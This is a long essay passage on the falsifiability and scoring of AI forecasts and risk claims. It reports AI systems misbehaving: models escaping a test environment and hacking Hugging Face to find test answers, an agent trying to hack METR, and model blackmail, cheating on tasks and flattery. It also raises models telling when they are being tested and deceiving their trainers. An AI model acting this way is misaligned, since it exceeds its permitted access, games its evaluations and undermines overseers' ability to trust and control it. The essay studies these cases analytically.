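The usual reply is that people who must act can't avoid estimating the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. Judged by expected cost, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. A government that turns it down because nobody can estimate the chance is acting as if the chance were below 0.2%, without having to defend that estimate.

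Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and reject those that make sense only if it is large, especially restrictions on AI development. This advice is sensible for policies with few downsides, but for those with serious downsides it favors people who believe the risk is small. A reader commenting on their essay objected that, given the uncertainty, governments should also want policies that work well if the risk is high. The reader also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions likely to increase existential risk. This is a judgment about the same probability that they consider too uncertain to guide policy.

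The reply has limits. A government may decline the safeguard because it doubts that the safeguard would work, or because it thinks that coercing people requires better evidence than an expected-cost calculation. The decision also requires only knowing whether the risk is above or below 0.2%. An adviser whose range is 1% to 20% can recommend the safeguard without choosing a figure. One whose range is 0.01% to 10% can't honestly say which side of the threshold the risk is on, but she can still state the range, which is much more informative than "AI could be dangerous".

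Another reader raised the more basic difficulty that the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what people do about it. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems reliable and controllable just to sell them. "A 10% chance of catastrophe" is therefore incomplete until the speakers say what they assume governments and companies will do. Two researchers who agree about everything else could give 2% and 20% if one expects strict regulation and the other none. Someone who refuses to answer may have noticed that the question is badly posed, although she could then say which assumptions she would need.

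People can also misunderstand one another when they use numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, estimated a 15% chance of an AI catastrophe and called herself an optimist, which baffled experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower, around 0.015%. They think experts are expressing vague fears as precise-looking figures, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

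Narayanan and Kapoor are happier with forecasts of AI milestones, because these can be checked often enough for forecasters to build a track record. But milestones become less meaningful as they are defined more precisely. When they wrote, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question's criteria required only good results in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

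### A confident claim with few tests

Uncertainty can excuse a vague claim only if the person making it is uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They are very confident of this outcome but say much less about what observers should see before it.

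Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to this combination in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have an interest in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory with implications for the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, rather than for the superintelligence itself as proof. They call a theory with no such implications "functionally unfalsifiable".

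According to the book, training gives an AI system drives that its makers neither intend nor foresee, much as evolution produced humans who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can shape a brain only indirectly, through genes, while training adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They therefore expect a much closer match between what a company trains for and what it gets.

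The two sides also disagree about existing evidence. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour that they say a theory of "alien drives" predicts, including blackmail by one of Anthropic's models, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery by ChatGPT. Barnett and colleagues reply that people blackmail, cheat and flatter too, so the list supports a theory of human drives. S.K., a commenter on their essay, counters that some chatbots have shown a fascination with spirals that few humans share. Both sides could claim the same list because nobody had specified in advance which behaviours would count as alien.

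Barnett and colleagues' argument doesn't fit the charge in their title. They observe that the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, yet millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, do. If this counts against the theory, the theory does have implications for present systems. Their stronger complaint is about how the theory's defenders respond to evidence. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easily companies would get them to behave in a friendly way, but have always maintained that such results fit their view. The experts on the Soviet Union whom Tetlock studied behaved similarly.

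Yudkowsky and Soares must also be consistent. Under the rules of probability, an observation makes a theory more likely only if its absence would have made the theory less likely. If the six kinds of misbehaviour support their view, several years of models that never cheated or blackmailed anyone would have counted against it.

Strictly speaking, the book's main claim is falsifiable, because a single superintelligence built by current methods that left humanity alive would refute it. But the claim isn't resolvable, because it has no date and no agreed test of superintelligence, and if it is true, nobody will be left to record the result. It is more useful to ask whether any evidence could count for or against the claim before a superintelligence is built.

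### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about how an AI system might cause human extinction. In its online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, they explain that the story "isn't a prediction" and that an outcome is often easier to foresee than the route to it. Every added detail makes a story less likely. If a chain has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole chain has about an 11% chance of happening. The ending can be far more likely if many other chains also lead to it. Similarly, a beginner playing against a top chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that she will lose.

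The reply is right that we can forecast an outcome without forecasting the steps that lead to it, but that doesn't justify much confidence in extinction. The beginner expects to lose because chess programs have repeatedly beaten strong players, whereas no superintelligence has a track record. Barnett and colleagues specifically dispute the claim that most paths lead to extinction.

People who can forecast an endpoint can usually also forecast something that happens before it. Climate scientists who project the temperature in 2100 also project it for 2050, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month. Nobody would fault her for not knowing what it is made of. By the same standard, Yudkowsky and Soares don't have to give their critics a timetable, but they should give them some earlier sign that would be less likely if they were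 wrong.

### Only one try

A second defence is that we may learn little from the earlier signs. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the period before an AI system can kill everyone from the period after. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second, with no chance to learn from a failed attempt. S.K. adds that no existing model could survive on its own or seize power, so a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. S.K. also argues that leading models can probably tell when someone is testing them.

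If so, both theories predict that today's models will mostly behave. Suppose that the optimists' theory gives a 99% chance that no model tries to seize power in a given year, and the pessimists' theory gives a 95% chance. A year without such an attempt multiplies the odds on the optimists' theory by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely would now give the optimists' theory about a 51% chance. These figures are invented, but they show why years of good behaviour can be some evidence for the optimists' theory, but only weak evidence.

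This defence succeeds against anyone who treats today's friendly chatbots as proof of safety. It also deprives the pessimists of evidence, so their confidence has to come from argument. One commenter on a forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay accepted this, arguing that if a person can work out how a capable model might deceive its trainers, we have reason to worry before any model does it. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but near-certainty requires much more. Raising belief in a theory from 10% to 50% takes considerations that are nine times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Raising it from 10% to 99% takes considerations that are about 900 times as likely, and an argument with several disputed steps is seldom that strong.

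Barnett and colleagues also doubt that there will be a sharp break between the two periods. They expect a long stretch in which AI systems are hard to switch off but can't take over the world, as they say is true of Microsoft today, and they expect people to be able to find and repair faults during that time. They cite OpenAI's models, which became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5. S.K. replies with AI 2027, a scenario in which a company's repairs seem to work until its models no longer reason in a form that people can read. AI 2027 gives dates for its events, so it is also a counterexample to the idea that pessimists never commit themselves.

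The two sides disagree about whether repairs that work on one generation of models still work on the next, more capable one. This can be observed before any catastrophe, but neither side has said how many failures, over what period, would settle the question.

### Is the optimists' claim any easier to test?

Some defenders of the pessimists reply that a claim can be tested only against a rival claim. People who warned of superintelligence took a real risk relative to those who thought AI would stall, since a long stall would have embarrassed them. They have risked little relative to optimists, who also expect superintelligence but think it will be safe, because both groups expect to see much the same things until late in AI's development. But the optimists have risked little too, since nobody has yet tried to make a superintelligence safe by trial and error.

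This is correct, and it makes "unfalsifiable" a poor reason to prefer one side. Barnett and colleagues' best-known comparison has the same weakness. They write that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but that we rightly dismiss the idea unless we have specific evidence for it. We dismiss it because long experience has taught us that colleagues who bring cookies are almost always being kind. We have no such experience with systems more capable than any human, so the comparison depends on the reference class that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing.

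The symmetry is limited, because the demand for evidence applies to people who are nearly sure, whether they expect extinction or dismiss it. Someone who says "I don't know whether our methods will carry over to superintelligence" has made no prediction that needs a test. The reply therefore works against confident optimists but not agnostics. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident than most people who worry about AI, so they have more to justify.

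### Who predicted the break-ins of 2026?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, reported that the escape happened during a security test. OpenAI said the models had done this to find the answers to the test.

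Chan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents hacked a private company. Here’s why it matters*, quotes two relevant statements made before the hack. In July 2022, Ajeya Cotra predicted that models might bypass "official channels" and seek rewards through "operational and computer security vulnerabilities". In their September 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a model able to run its own code "could probably find some way to break out of the container running it". On the other side of the debate, Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the most plausible risks were those with direct precedents, such as reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend).

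Cotra came closest, since she named the motive and the method four years early. Yudkowsky and Soares described the escape as something a model would be able to do, but didn't say that one would do it. Barnett and colleagues identified the right kind of fault, but they mentioned it to contrast ordinary problems with extinction and didn't suggest that it might lead to a break-in at another company. None of these statements included a deadline or a probability, so none would have been wrong if 2026 had passed without an incident.

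Another commenter on the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay thinks that Yudkowsky deserves little credit for foreseeing such failures, because researchers had seen reward hacking by 1998. In a paper from that year, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards a target and no penalty for moving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to have discovered the problem. But Yudkowsky's prediction went further, because it said that much more capable systems would still have the fault and would break through computer security because of it.

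OpenAI's accidental hack of Hugging Face became easier to foresee as it approached. According to Chan, METR had catalogued 44 cases of AI agents knowingly overstepping their instructions by May 2026, including one in which a model tried to hack METR's own systems. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after the hack was disclosed, argues that earlier tests had already shown that leading models could carry out such an attack, although the details would have been hard to predict.

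Other claims of foresight are weaker. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* mentions exercises that the Institute for Security and Technology ran in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at an AI company. People rehearse for many emergencies they consider unlikely, so an exercise isn't a forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander argues that the break-in matches what he and his co-authors had written about agents trained to succeed at tasks, but he was judging his own work after the event.

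*How prescient was the early AI safety community* (2026) reports an attempt at a broader check, in which its original author asked the AI model Claude to assess four documents written before 2015. His summary of both a 2006 paper by Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was that the author had largely understood the danger but largely misjudged what kind of technology would produce it. He hadn't vetted the assessments, and he chose the documents after an incident that seemed to confirm them. A fairer check would include sceptics' writings from the same years.

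The break-in does little to settle the main dispute, because Barnett and colleagues expected reward hacking as much as Yudkowsky and Soares did. It counts somewhat against the idea that each generation of models is easier to control, since Chan knows of no earlier confirmed case in which a leading model broke into another company's live systems by itself. That evidence is weaker because, as Alexander points out, OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards and given them a test about hacking. To learn more from the next incident, we would need optimists to say beforehand how much OpenAI's repairs should reduce such behaviour, and pessimists to say which repairs will fail.

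### Statements that many people can sign

Vague wording can also help people show that they agree on something. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

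The sentence has no date, no probability and no description of how extinction would come about. Fewer people would have signed it if it had included any of these. If it had put the risk at 3% or more by 2100, about half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament could not honestly have signed it. A threshold of 12% would have ruled out about three-quarters. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% can both believe that governments should give the risk priority, and readers of the list of signatories learn that people with very different views, including competitors, agree on at least that much.

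Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the 2023 statement but call it "admirably blunt", because nobody could mistake it for a measurement. The people who signed it were recommending a priority, and they could still publish their own odds. By contrast, readers of the estimate on Yugoslavia that Sherman Kent helped to write expected to learn from it how likely an invasion was, and the people who wrote it didn't know that they disagreed about this.

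People can still sign a joint statement to get credit for concern without committing to anything. A company's chief executive can sign one and go on building the same systems at the same speed. Readers can't tell from the statement which signatories are doing this, but a journalist can ask each of them for a probability, or at least a range, and what their company would do differently if the probability were higher.

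## The view that attention rewards bold predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Both were badly wrong about the timing, but neither lost much standing over it. Simon won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978, seven years before his deadline. Their field fared worse, as the British government cut its support for AI research after a critical review by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973.

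Some critics of AI companies think the same incentives apply today. A striking, dated prediction brings press coverage and investment immediately, and by the time it fails, most people have forgotten it. In the payoff model above, an attention reward of 2 points, received as soon as the speaker makes the claim, would lower the confidence needed for a precise claim from 80% to 30%. If this view is right, the main fault in public talk about AI is carelessness rather than vagueness, and asking speakers for dates may only produce more unreliable dates.

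### Writing 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) covered the remarks three days later. The caption under Amodei's photograph dropped the "may", turning his second remark into a flat prediction that AI would be writing all code in a year.

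The forecast had a deadline, September 2025, but no probability and no method for counting the code. "The code" could mean all the code in the world or the code at one company. Programmers usually count the lines they merge, or add to a codebase that colleagues use or customers receive. A wider count would include short scripts that someone runs once and deletes, and AI writes a larger share of those.

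ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* treated the forecast as a claim about the whole industry and judged it far from true. In September 2025 a columnist at The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to assess the forecast, and Claude gave it an F.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, read Amodei's forecast more generously, as covering only the code at Anthropic. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published about seven months after the forecast, he estimated that AI was writing around half of the company's merged lines. A minority of teams had reached 90%. If the count included all code of any use, the company-wide share was probably nearer 90% than 50%. He thought the forecast would come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. He calculated that if he had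 published full odds beforehand, he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning that his odds would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei's did.

Amodei didn't concede that his prediction was wrong. He told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied "on many teams" and "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first answer. Greenblatt blames Amodei more than the journalists, because Amodei had a reason to make both his forecast and AI progress look good and didn't clearly correct the record.

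The technology blogger John Gruber saved the forecast, expecting to laugh at it a year later. When the time came, he wrote in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be generating 90% of new lines of code, and that Amodei had been wrong mainly because his remarks were "too facile". If Gruber is right, Amodei was off by months, much less than the decades by which Simon missed.

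But the share of code lines that AI writes is a poor measure of how much work it has taken over. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude sped them up by only 20–40% at a time when, by Greenblatt's estimate, it was probably writing most of their merged code. A reader objected that good companies hold engineers responsible for the quality of what they merge, so a 90% share should make them at least four times as productive. That would follow only if engineers spent nearly all their time writing code. If they spend 30% of their time writing code and AI takes over 90% of that work, their work as a whole takes 27% less time, which makes them about 1.4 times as fast.

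The episode partly supports the idea that attention rewards boldness. The forecast spread within days, and the most careful check appeared seven months later on a research organisation's blog. Still, several journalists returned to the forecast when the deadline passed, so a famous person's dated prediction isn't simply forgotten. Greenblatt, by contrast, worried that grading like his would discourage executives from making specific predictions, and he promised to praise those who made meaningful short-term forecasts.

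### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Also in March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations on AI policy. Its blog post about them said that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The document sent to the White House said only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". But it also stated flatly that somebody would build the technology during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. The blog post cited Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* for its date, though the essay had said that powerful AI could arrive in 2026 but might take much longer. The essay therefore allowed for a delay past mid-2027, which would prove the blog post's forecast wrong.

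Amodei's essay describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and able to do anything a person can do through a computer. It could work alone for days or weeks, and its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The description combines abilities that needn't arrive together, since a system might prove unsolved theorems long before it can write an extremely good novel.

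In November 2025 Greenblatt tried to operationalise the forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He inferred that powerful AI should be able to do almost all of the work in three areas:

- AI research and development, with progress at least as fast as people would make.
- Scientific research that people can do remotely, at any given company in most of the relevant fields.
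- The vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would consider the forecast clearly false if AI systems obviously couldn't do these things by the start of July 2027. He suggested focusing on AI research, because staff at AI companies could judge it fairly easily. Anthropic had given no probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%. He gave it 6% himself, though he expected such systems within ten years and thought society was badly underprepared for them.

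Greenblatt also wanted a way to tell earlier who was right. Anthropic had published no milestones for 2026 apart from Amodei's remark about code, so he constructed some for it. He compressed the timetable of AI 2027, the scenario by the AI Futures Project, to 60% of its length so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027.

| Date | Speed of research engineers | Tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
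| March 2026 | 1.8 times normal | One day of an engineer's work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | Research engineering almost fully automated | |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look much like the March row, with engineers working 1.75 times as fast and AI typically managing tasks of nearly a day. METR's time horizons allow a rough check, because he guessed that horizons on a company's own engineering tasks were about half those on METR's. Halving Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early March gives 6 hours, a little short of a working day. By late November, according to press coverage of METR's new task set, the latest models were finishing about a week's work, or roughly 20 hours when halved. That is far less than the two weeks due in June but far more than Greenblatt expected for December.

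The comparison is loose, since the factor of one half was a guess based on 2025 models and companies may have stronger models that METR hasn't measured. But even if AI had reached the June milestones, Greenblatt would have raised his 6% only to about 15%. He had also said that if the outcome fell between the two timetables, he would expect progress to accelerate sooner and Anthropic should probably move its date later. Anthropic's forecast stays formally open until July 2027, but the company already has good reason to revise it.

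### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set itself a target with a nearer deadline. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, which cites Engadget. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called these "internal goals" and said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Announcing a goal is safer than making a forecast, because people excuse a missed goal as ambition but often take a met goal as proof of foresight.

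The description of the intern changed over the following year. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported plans for an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that take a person a few days. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, "according to our measurements", the company had reached the goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

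The length of the tasks stayed the same, but "under human direction" replaced "autonomous". The two can be compatible, since a human intern also takes instructions and then works alone. It therefore matters how often people had to step in. OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intern who needs help with most jobs of that length may be useful, but most people wouldn't call that intern autonomous. OpenAI gave no equivalent figure for tasks lasting several days, which are the ones its definition mentions.

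Much of the other evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. eWeek points out that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. One person can run several agents at once, and an agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds to the total.

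Other figures are closer to measuring results. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they also had much more computing power. They asked human colleagues for technical help less often. Agents' success rate rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty, but an AI system decided which attempts had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced.

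Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and judged its own success. The complaint is fair, although OpenAI also supplied the best evidence against its own conclusion. OpenAI probably did reach its goal by the September definition, but the case is much weaker by the March wording, and no outsider can settle it without knowing how agents perform unaided on tasks that take several days. OpenAI now plans an automated researcher for March 2028 and could avoid the same problem by publishing the criteria well before then.

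This example fits the attention view only in part. The date was bold but may turn out to have been roughly right, and Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic overall. The company celebrated, but *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki also warned of growing dangers that same weekend and said he hoped the industry would slow down.

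### AI 2027

People who worry about AI have also made bold predictions with dates. The best known is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and superintelligence follows during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a similar scenario in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his co-author Scott Alexander calls the earlier scenario a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed, and says OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it. If so, Kokotajlo gained from being specific and at least partly from being right.

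The authors graded their predictions for 2025 the following February. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most descriptive predictions were on schedule. Some misses were large. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

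The 65% depends on how the graders combine their results. Seven of the fifteen measurable predictions concerned computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. Averaging all fifteen gives 75%, and taking the median gives 84%. The graders preferred to combine the results by category so that computing power would count only once, which made their own forecast look worse. The result for METR's 80% time horizon also depends on which forecast they grade. The horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace implied by the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

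Grading the descriptive claims took more judgement. The authors counted the scenario's claim that companies would update their models "frequently" as correct. A reader thought it deserved a B or B minus, because he had taken "frequently" to mean every day or week. Even in a forecast full of numbers and dates, some claims can be read sympathetically.

At 65% of the original pace, the rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. They expected to remain unsure at the end of 2026 whether the climb would start in 2027. One of their markers for the end of 2026 is an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. The latest models can reportedly handle a week of work, which suggests that progress is still behind, especially if METR's figure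 uses the easier 50% standard.

Many readers remembered only the year in the title. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the authors had to explain in January 2026 that they had never been confident of human-level AI in 2027, and that journalists had misreported how their views had changed. Their choice of title contributed to the confusion, but it probably also won them readers. They have kept their audience despite the slower pace. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, as the AI Futures Project announced. But the invitation doesn't prove that nobody cares about mistakes, because the group may have kept its audience by publishing its errors and revising its dates, which can make people trust it.

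### Are extinction warnings advertising?

Under a harsher version of the attention view, AI companies gain even from warnings about their own products. The argument intensified on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger agreed with Coxon, put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

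Coxon's sentence includes a date, but the word "could" means that no outcome would prove it wrong. Hubinger gave an event, a date and a probability, which is far more informative, but ten years of survival wouldn't refute him either. His estimate implies a 90% chance of survival, while someone who puts the risk at 0.1% expects it with 99.9% probability, so survival would shift the odds towards the lower risk estimate by a factor of only 1.11. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought it reckless to ignore them, because the people giving them had seen unreleased models.

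Some critics don't accuse the researchers of lying. Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) argues that a sincere warning can still work as advertising, because people will assume that a technology able to end civilisation can also answer emails. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls this "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it, but he doesn't doubt Coxon's or Hubinger's good faith. The timing still encouraged suspicion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Hubinger wrote weeks before a planned share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and that many people took his post for either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing".

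Coxon's finances are the most direct answer. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation of the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which gave him some financial interest, but someone trying to make money from the warning would have waited until November to leave.

The fears are also older than the companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that this makes the charge of a corporate stunt "demonstrably false", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. The history shows that marketing didn't create the idea, but it doesn't explain why an executive repeats it today.

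The warnings were not obviously good for business either. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic's share sale paused until somebody had investigated the claims. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to halt AI development. Anthropic would also have to describe its risks to investors in a share prospectus, where alarming statements carry legal weight. In a discussion reported by 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), TechCrunch editors suggested that investors may still read danger as a sign of technical leadership and pay more for it. One of the editors replied that the year's incidents looked less like publicity than like companies failing to control their models.

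Critics can fit the advertising theory to almost any behaviour. When Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but held it back, one commentator saw a costly sacrifice for safety. *Against credulous AI hype* suggests instead that the company was building excitement for a product that wasn't ready. Cal Newport, a fierce critic of Anthropic, offers a third motive. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the company could drop its most dangerous work and lose almost no revenue, and guesses that it carries on because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. If warnings count as advertising "intentional or not", as Serazio writes, then refuting the theory requires evidence about their effects rather than about motives, such as a finding that customers or investors who read a warning valued the company no more highly than those who didn't.

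Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private, which fits the reputational view better. If that is true, they are understating their beliefs in public, and attention is not the only thing they care about. His testimony is second-hand, but Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, supported part of it by writing that more senior staff tended to be more worried.

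Audience figures give some support to the view that boldness attracts attention, but a number and a frightening outcome aren't enough to guarantee it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with the vaguer warning that "the world is in peril", about 1 million people saw it in the first 48 hours. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, which complained that safety had come second to "shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Geoffrey Hinton gave odds of 10% to 20% in 2023 without any effect comparable to that of Coxon's post. Lichtenberg thinks the moment mattered more than the message, because the public had turned against data centres during 2026. He adds that a post can spread mostly because it is already spreading, whether or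 not it is true.

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published on a campaign group's website, Jones (2026) complains that journalists repeat extinction estimates of "10%, 20%, maybe even 30%" without asking for evidence, which leaves the public unable to tell a real danger from a publicity campaign. He also lists earlier technology forecasts that failed, including Bill Gates's prediction in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years. Gates's forecast had a clear deadline and clearly failed, but the deadlines for the extinction estimates are still years away, so they don't belong on a list of failed forecasts.

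### Keeping score in public

Several public ledgers now record AI predictions and their outcomes, which could help if people rarely remember the failed ones. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the industry, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next year and grades them in the following edition. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right forecasts and 59% if they are excluded.

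None of these percentages measures skill by itself. Foreseeing half of a year's surprises is much harder than correctly predicting, every year, that a company will release a new model. If the forecaster gave probabilities, readers could calculate Brier scores and compare the forecaster with others who answered the same questions.

The AI Prophecy Index tracks predictions by three well-known forecasters. As of May 2026, it listed 22 each by Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner and 12 by Ajeya Cotra. Its hit rate covers only the predictions it has marked right or wrong, which favours small, near-term claims. Suppose a forecaster makes ten modest claims about the next two years and ten enormous ones about the next decade. If eight of the modest claims come true and all the enormous ones fail, the hit rate will stay at 80% for years before falling to 40%.

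Aschenbrenner's record depends heavily on how his predictions are scored. In a 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher predicted that large technology companies would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. The AI Prophecy Index marks this as confirmed based on the combined cloud-computing revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, much of which has nothing to do with AI. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* doesn't count the prediction as a win, because revenue from AI itself was well behind his figure. The scorecard lists his largest claims, which made the essay famous, as open or pending. They include an explosion in machine intelligence between 2027 and 2029.

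Loose wording causes similar trouble after the deadline has passed. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted that by 2025 AI models would largely stop "hallucinating", or stating falsehoods as facts, but nobody had agreed beforehand how many errors "largely" allowed. *AI 136 a song and dance* describes a survey in which a large majority of respondents thought he had been wrong, while a minority insisted he was right. The author sided with the majority but thought the forecast had come closer than its critics admitted.

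Ledgers may discourage careless bold predictions, but they do nothing to discourage vague ones. The AI Prophecy Index lists Cotra's forecast of time horizons above 100 hours by the end of 2026, which she raised from 24 hours after that proved too low. The index can therefore record a miss for her, but it can't for a commentator who makes only vague claims.

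## How US law treats vague and specific company statements

A company that misleads investors about AI can damage its public record, and in the United States the people who bought its shares can also sue for their losses. Judges have spent decades deciding which company statements are too vague to be false and which warnings are specific enough to protect the company that gave them. If companies choose their words to protect themselves, we would expect them to be vague where judges excuse vagueness and specific where judges require detail.

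### Hopes too vague to be false

Investors can sue over a statement only if it is material. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a statement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Courts usually find that general self-praise, which they call "puffery", fails this test. After the energy company Enron collapsed, shareholders of JPMorgan Chase, which had helped finance it, sued the bank for describing its risk management as "highly disciplined". A federal appeals court in New York rejected their claims in 2009, ruling that no reasonable investor would rely on such general statements.

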